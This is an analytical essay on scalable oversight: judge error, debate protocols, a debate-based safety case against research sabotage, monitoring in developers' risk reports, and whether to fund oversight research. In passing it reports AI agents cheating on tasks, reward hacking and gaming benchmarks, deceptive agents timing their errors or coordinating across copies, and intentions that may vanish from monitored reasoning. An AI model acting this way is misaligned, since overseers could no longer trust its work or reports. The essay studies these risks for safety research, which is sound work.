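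There is evidence that language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. When one model graded another, it overrated weaker models, because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too, and underrated stronger ones, because it rejected correct answers to questions it got wrong. We should therefore expect a judge to underrate a newer model that is stronger than it is.

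Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that corrects for accuracy. They also found that judges favour models that make similar mistakes. For example, a Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). In weak-to-strong training, students gained more from teachers that were less like them. Much, but not all, of that relationship disappeared after the team accounted for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student.

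These are correlations, and nobody has yet made a model less similar to its judge without also changing its ability. They still give a developer a reason to include a critic from another company in the pilot. That critic may cost no more per call. If it catches faults that the usual critic and judge both miss, the lines fitted with the usual critic underestimated what a protocol can do.

### Three cases

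A very cheap label can make up for any amount of random error but not for shared errors, so the calculation has to treat the two separately. A method's blind spot is the share of answers it gets wrong however often the developer repeats the judgement. The developer first rules out any method whose blind spot is larger than the task can tolerate, then chooses the remaining method with the lowest price per unit of value. That is the price of a label divided by (1 − 2e)², where e now covers only random error.

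The table below allows a blind spot of at most 5%. The model prices for reports and research are the Opus prices from Elasky and colleagues, and the rest are assumptions made to illustrate the calculation.

| Task and method | Price of a label | Random error | Blind spot | Price per unit of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code: automatic tests | $0.01 | 0% | 3% | $0.01 |
| Code: model judge and critique | $0.02 | 8% | 4% | $0.03 |
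| Code: expert, one hour | $120 | 5% | 1% | $148 |
| Report: model judge and critique | $0.76 | 10% | 8% | $1.19 |
| Report: expert, 33 minutes | $66 | 14% | 3% | $127 |
| Report: expert, 30 minutes and 3 with a critique | $66.33 | 10% | 3% | $104 |
| Research: model debate | $1.55 | 15% | Unknown | $3.16 |
| Research: expert, one week | $4,800 | 20% | Unknown | $13,333 |

Tests are the best choice for code that is easy to test, because they are cheap and give the same verdict every time. A critic adds little to the verdict, but for about a cent it can reduce the blind spot by suggesting another test, such as a cancellation on 29 February. If the task allowed a blind spot of only 2%, tests alone would fail the first step, and the developer would have to find better tests or pay the expert.

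**Reports that an expert can check.** Here the model judge is about a hundred times cheaper than the expert per unit of value, but its blind spot rules it out. The remaining choice is how the expert should spend 33 minutes. The critique costs 33 cents, so it repays its cost if it lowers the expert's random error from 14% to 13.9%. If invented objections raise the error to 15% instead, the price per unit of value rises from $127 to about $135, and the expert would have done better to keep reading. The critique could also fail the first step, because an expert who starts to trust the critic may inherit its blind spot. If the expert's own blind spot rises from 3% to above 5%, a lower price no longer matters.

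**Research that nobody can check quickly.** A debate costs $1.55 and an expert's week costs $4,800, so price is no obstacle to using debate. 

The first step is the obstacle, because nobody knows either method's blind spot. To show with 95% confidence that a method is wrong less than 5% of the time, a developer needs it to judge 59 answers of known quality without a mistake. If each answer takes an expert a week, the 59 answers cost about $283,000.

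Even that would not be enough, because an expert who is wrong 20% of the time can't supply answers of known quality. Using the majority answer of five such experts would raise the cost to $1.4 million and would still be wrong about 6% of the time, if their mistakes were independent. The result would also go out of date as training changed the model's work.

Tests of existing judges give little reason to skip the audit. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested model judges of AI research agents and found that they were less accurate at picking the one verified piece of work from a group with four to seven flawed ones than at comparing it with one flawed piece at a time. Training also rewards the highest-scoring of several attempts, so accuracy in single comparisons probably overstates how well a judge would do there. The records of an agent's whole process were harder to judge, and their length made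 judging them cost more. A developer with a research budget would therefore gain little from cheaper debates and much more from problems that the models have never seen and whose answers took experts months to establish.

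## Deciding what to use now and what to fund

A developer choosing how to label next month's training data can ignore any protocol that does worse than a cheaper method in a pilot. A funder also has to consider later performance, because the same protocol may beat the cheaper method in four years and may take that long to build. If work starts only once the protocol would be the better choice, developers would have to wait years to use it. Starting early avoids that delay but risks spending money on something nobody ends up using.

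### What developers rely on now

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes two kinds of safeguards for its staff's use of AI. Automated monitors read transcripts after the fact, while sandboxes, classifiers and pull request reviews can stop an action before it does harm. These are single graders and automatic barriers, consistent with Bodkin and colleagues' finding that no frontier developer has documented using a scalable oversight protocol in production. The report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, which resembles a single critique.

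These graders work on a very large scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained access to real companies' systems during security tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a fourth, because the AI agent doing the search overlooked some transcripts. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

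Reading those 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each would have taken one person about 77 working years. Debating each scanned transcript would not have prevented the original miss either, because the scan did not cover the transcripts that mattered. Anthropic fixed this by searching more widely.

Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that any of its models has severe misalignment that is both pervasive and undetected, but if one did, it rates its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed these claims for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low in July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far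 from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and used only the internal version of the report, so it did not test the monitors directly.

Limited capability will protect people less as models improve, perhaps soon. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Outsiders can't easily check how soon that protection will weaken. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted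 most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

These reviews suggest that developers will need better oversight, possibly within a few years, but they don't show that debate would provide it.

### A safety argument built on debate

Buhl and colleagues worked out what debate would have to achieve before a developer could rely on it. They did so in the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The plan works like this:

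1. Developers train the agent through debate until neither player can do better by changing its strategy.
2. They place it in a datacentre with no outside connection and give it a research question.
3. It works for about 12 hours, doing what would take a person one or two weeks. Debates assess its actions, and developers keep training it on the outcomes.
4. It returns a research paper. A version of the model trained as a checker then debates the paper several times, and developers use the paper only if it passes every debate.
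5. They reset the datacentre before the next question.

The debates continue for as long as the agent is in use, so the plan has running costs that the original debate proposal was meant to avoid. Strict checking also discards good work. If each of ten debates has an independent 5% chance of rejecting a sound paper, about 40% of sound papers will fail at least one.

The safety case makes four claims, and each still lacks important evidence:

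| Claim | What is missing | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has learned to play the debate game well | Proof that it isn't holding back good arguments | In the first attempt to train prover-estimator debate, neither player learned much |
| An agent that plays well gives correct answers nearly all the time | Stable arguments on real questions, and human judges without large systematic errors | Debate slowed judge hacking in maths, but Recchia and colleagues found that research made people surer of wrong answers |
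| Its error rate stays low during use | Retraining that keeps up as its work changes | The main debate-training experiments did not cover continued training during use |
| A few errors can't cause serious harm | A good estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take | Analysis of possible attacks, with no experiment |

The fourth claim depends heavily on the error rate. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and needs ten bad ones to sabotage the research. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more is about one in nine million when 0.1% of its actions are bad, and 54% when 1% are bad. Buhl and colleagues count any incorrect answer as an error, and the model that Google DeepMind trained with debate still got a quarter of its maths problems wrong.

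A deceptive agent's errors would not be independent, because it could save them for a single run or spread one plan over several. Resetting the datacentre is meant to prevent coordination between runs, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

Buhl and colleagues call the lack of proof for the first claim a major gap, because training can't reward an objection that the critic never tries. One proposed test is to freeze the proposer and train the critic further. If the proposer's reward then falls sharply, the critic had probably been missing better objections. They also suggest using interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to look for unexplored strategies, and expect entirely new methods of this kind will be necessary.

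Buhl and colleagues say that their argument isn't strong with current techniques. They present it as a way to identify missing research, and it became the basis for the alignment section of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda. The gaps are a good reason to fund the work early, because each one suggests an experiment, and some of those experiments would be useful even if debate fails. For example, a better understanding of systematic human error would help anyone who pays people to label data.

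*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that alignment researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" from engineering without the methods behind it. Engineers in other safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, while alignment researchers tend to use one to justify a finished system. Buhl and colleagues could answer that they wrote their sketch to guide the design of a system that didn't exist yet, but they still started with debate and asked what would make it safe enough. An engineer who started with the hazard of a false research paper might prefer to have a second team repeat the experiment.

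A post titled *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* raises a different problem: the argument for safety is partly circular, because people need trustworthy AI help to judge whether an AI system is trustworthy. Supporters of debate can reply that nobody has to trust the critic, because it earns its reward by exposing real flaws. However, some circularity remains in the plan by Buhl and colleagues, because a model also simulates the human judge, and they accept that this model might deliberately misrepresent human judgement.

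The same post suggests a precaution that takes little effort: collect human judgements both with and without AI help, and deploy a system only if both are favourable. The billing reviewer could record one verdict before reading the critique and another after, and the company would release the program only if the reviewer approved it both times. A misleading critique could then never cause the release of a bad program, though it could still block a good one.

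### Better graders and cheaper checks

Money spent on better tests, larger graders or more expert time improves labels immediately. Shlegeris's *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024) gives a reason to think such spending could help a lot. Shlegeris thinks the case of an AI system that takes many actions, each of which a person could assess given enough time, is more important than the often-discussed case of an action too subtle for anyone to understand. Assessing every action that thoroughly would be too expensive, so the practical limit is the budget for each action. The first AI systems that pose serious risks may not be much smarter than people, and Shlegeris finds it implausible that a dangerous action by such a system would escape detection if the whole project's budget went into checking it.

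For example, a company with $100 million to check 100 million actions has $1 for each. That buys a verdict with one critique at the Opus prices, or 30 seconds of an expert's time. But if the company spends 50 cents on an automatic check of every action, the other $50 million pays for 25 minutes of an expert's time on each of the most suspicious 1%. This works only if the automatic check puts dangerous actions in that 1%.

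Shlegeris also separates the cost of a check from how long it takes. An agent that must wait for approval before each command will get little done if each verdict takes 11 minutes, as a human-judged debate did in one of the earlier experiments. Slow protocols are therefore better for auditing actions afterward than for approving them in advance, unless the action is rare and important.

Shlegeris values any method that gives better oversight for less human time, and one commenter points to doubly-efficient debate as the purest example. So this isn't an argument against protocols, but it does mean that a protocol has to beat a stronger grader on both price and quality. At today's prices, a single critique sometimes does, but a full debate rarely does. The discussion of the post also suggests that larger models may learn from fewer examples, which would favour spending on experts, as the results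 from Mallen and Belrose do.

The main objection to better baselines is that a larger budget doesn't remove errors that graders share. Supporters can reply that graders improve with each generation of models, and that automatic tests and graders from other companies add different strengths. But more accurate models also tend to share more errors, so this reply may become weaker as models improve, which is when oversight matters most.

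### Letting models do the research

If AI agents can do alignment research, they might develop in months a protocol that would take people years, and there would be less reason to start early. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested agents on ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method and submit its code to an AI monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes and received scores on three to five benchmarks.

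A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. The researchers combined these shares with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if there was even one benchmark it didn't improve. They also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

The best methods closed 26% of the gap for sycophancy and 96% for reward hacking, the lowest and highest results. All ten also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model calls, so a full run for one failure cost up to $960. That is less than the $1,200 one human researcher would earn in eight hours at the study's rate.

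On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while proposals from six experienced researchers closed 20%. This comparison was less even, because the agents' figure came from the best of more than 150 attempts in a run and the researchers could not test or revise their ideas. According to Anthropic, the agents' best method for deception did 20% better than the best human proposal, a much smaller lead. Chen and colleagues take the result as evidence for dividing the work, with people choosing the benchmarks and refining the methods that agents find.

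In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The test covered only the same ten failures, and the team did not check whether the gains would survive extensive further training.

The objection comes partly from the study itself. Chen and colleagues chose these failures because benchmarks can measure them, and they list scalable oversight among hard-to-supervise tasks. They cite an argument by Bowkis and others that automated researchers can be dangerous on such tasks because flawed human judgement lets their mistakes through. The study therefore shows that agents can improve a score that can be checked automatically, but not that they can design a protocol for work nobody can score. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that it is hard to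 tell whether developers' training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks.

Agents also cheat, as they did in Anthropic's earlier weak-to-strong study. Here a monitor caught cheating in 39 of about 1,600 runs. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases, because the model's bad intentions still tend to appear in its written reasoning. That may not last, because grading models' reasoning during training could teach them to keep those intentions out of it. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses how much Anthropic has exposed its models' reasoning to such grading.

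Resolution, a new research organisation, argues that theory has more sources of ground truth than research that only tries to raise a score. A computer can check a proof about debate, even one written by an AI system, but it can't confirm that the proof's assumptions hold for a tired code reviewer. Automation may therefore speed up theory and well-measured experiments first, while tests that rely on people and expert-checked answers remain slow. That makes the slower tests a good use of early funding.

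### Who pays for the work

The largest grant in this area is to Resolution, which will receive up to $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Of that, $108 million is the base and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes this as Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant ever and says Geoffrey Irving leads Resolution. The grant funds alignment theory and experiments in general, so the total doesn't show how much will be spent on debate. It also excludes large training runs, so developers would have to test debate on their biggest models themselves.

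Resolution argues that such funding is urgent because superintelligence might arrive within a few years and the companies building it have more money and faster feedback than independent researchers. Going from a first conversation to a confirmed grant took six weeks.

Other grants are far smaller. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave Samet Oymak $100,000 for research on scalable oversight, one of three grants supporting the work. Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety research on open-weight models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). These credits could pay for a small debate-training experiment but not for expert judges.

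Some of the most useful missing evidence would cost little by comparison. A trial of critiques with human reviewers needs about 350 faulty programs per group. With an equal number of sound programs and an hour per review, the labour would cost $168,000. Paying an expert for a week's work on each of 59 research problems would cost another $283,000. Together these are less than 0.3% of Resolution's grant, although finding suitable programs and problems would add to the cost.

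### Starting now or waiting two years

A funder can compare starting a programme now with waiting two years for better evidence. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a debate programme costs $40 million, takes four years and has a 25% chance of producing a protocol that works. The probability that the crossover has arrived rises by five percentage points each year. After the crossover, each year without the protocol causes $500 million in losses that the best baseline would not have prevented. If the funder waits, the new evidence has a 50% chance of correctly showing that the programme isn't worth funding.

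A programme that starts now is ready in year four, and one that starts in two years is ready in year six. The value of starting now depends on when the crossover arrives:

- Before year four (a 20% chance), starting now avoids two years of losses.
- Between years four and six (a 10% chance), it avoids one year on average.
- After year six, it avoids none, because either programme would be ready in time.

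The expected saving is 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.5 years of losses, so starting now is worth 0.25 × $500 million × 0.5 = $62.5 million. Waiting is worth 0.5 × $40 million = $20 million, because there is a 50% chance that the funder avoids paying for the programme. The funder should therefore start now.

The next table changes one input at a time and shows where waiting becomes the better choice.

| Input | Value in the example | Waiting is better if it is |
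|---|---|---|
| Programme cost | $40 million | Above $125 million |
| Time to build | 4 years | Below about 7 months |
| Chance of the crossover in each year | 5 percentage points | Below 1.6 points |
| Chance that the programme works | 25% | Below 8% |
| Avoidable loss per year | $500 million | Below $160 million |

The cost would have to more than triple to change the decision, and a funder can usually estimate it more accurately than that. The avoidable loss is much less certain because it depends on how good the baseline becomes. If stronger graders prevented 80% of the $500 million loss, only $100 million would remain for debate to prevent. Starting now would then be worth $12.5 million, and the funder should wait. So a funder considering debate has a reason to pay for good tests of the baseline.

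If a catastrophe could cost trillions of dollars, almost any programme to prevent it passes this test, including poor ones, so the funder should then compare programmes with each other. A $40 million programme on better graders with a 50% chance of preventing half the loss would be worth as much as the debate programme, which has a 25% chance of preventing all of it.

A funder can also release the money in stages. The second part of Resolution's grant depends on hiring and computing needs. For a debate programme, a funder could instead tie later payments to results, such as whether a trained critic beats several averaged critiques from an untrained one at the same cost.

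### Choosing an action

A developer can use a pilot's results to choose among four actions. The pilot should use answers of known quality that were held out of training.

| What the pilot or training run shows | Action | When to reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests or a single grader meet the task's error limit, or the critic is no more accurate than the judge | Keep the baseline | When the model or the judge changes |
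| The critic is more accurate than the judge, the judge rejects most false critiques, and the label gains more in value than in price | Add one critique | When the judge starts to accept false critiques, or the developer trusts the critic enough to use its verdict alone |
| In training, the grader's reward keeps rising while accuracy falls, and neither a stronger grader nor early stopping gives a good enough model | Pilot debate training with short critiques, alongside a baseline with the same computing budget | When the critic wins almost every case, or debate fails to beat the baseline |
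| Nobody has enough answers of known quality to measure the blind spot, and the need could arrive before a protocol is ready | Fund research only, starting with the missing answers | When there are enough answers to run a pilot |
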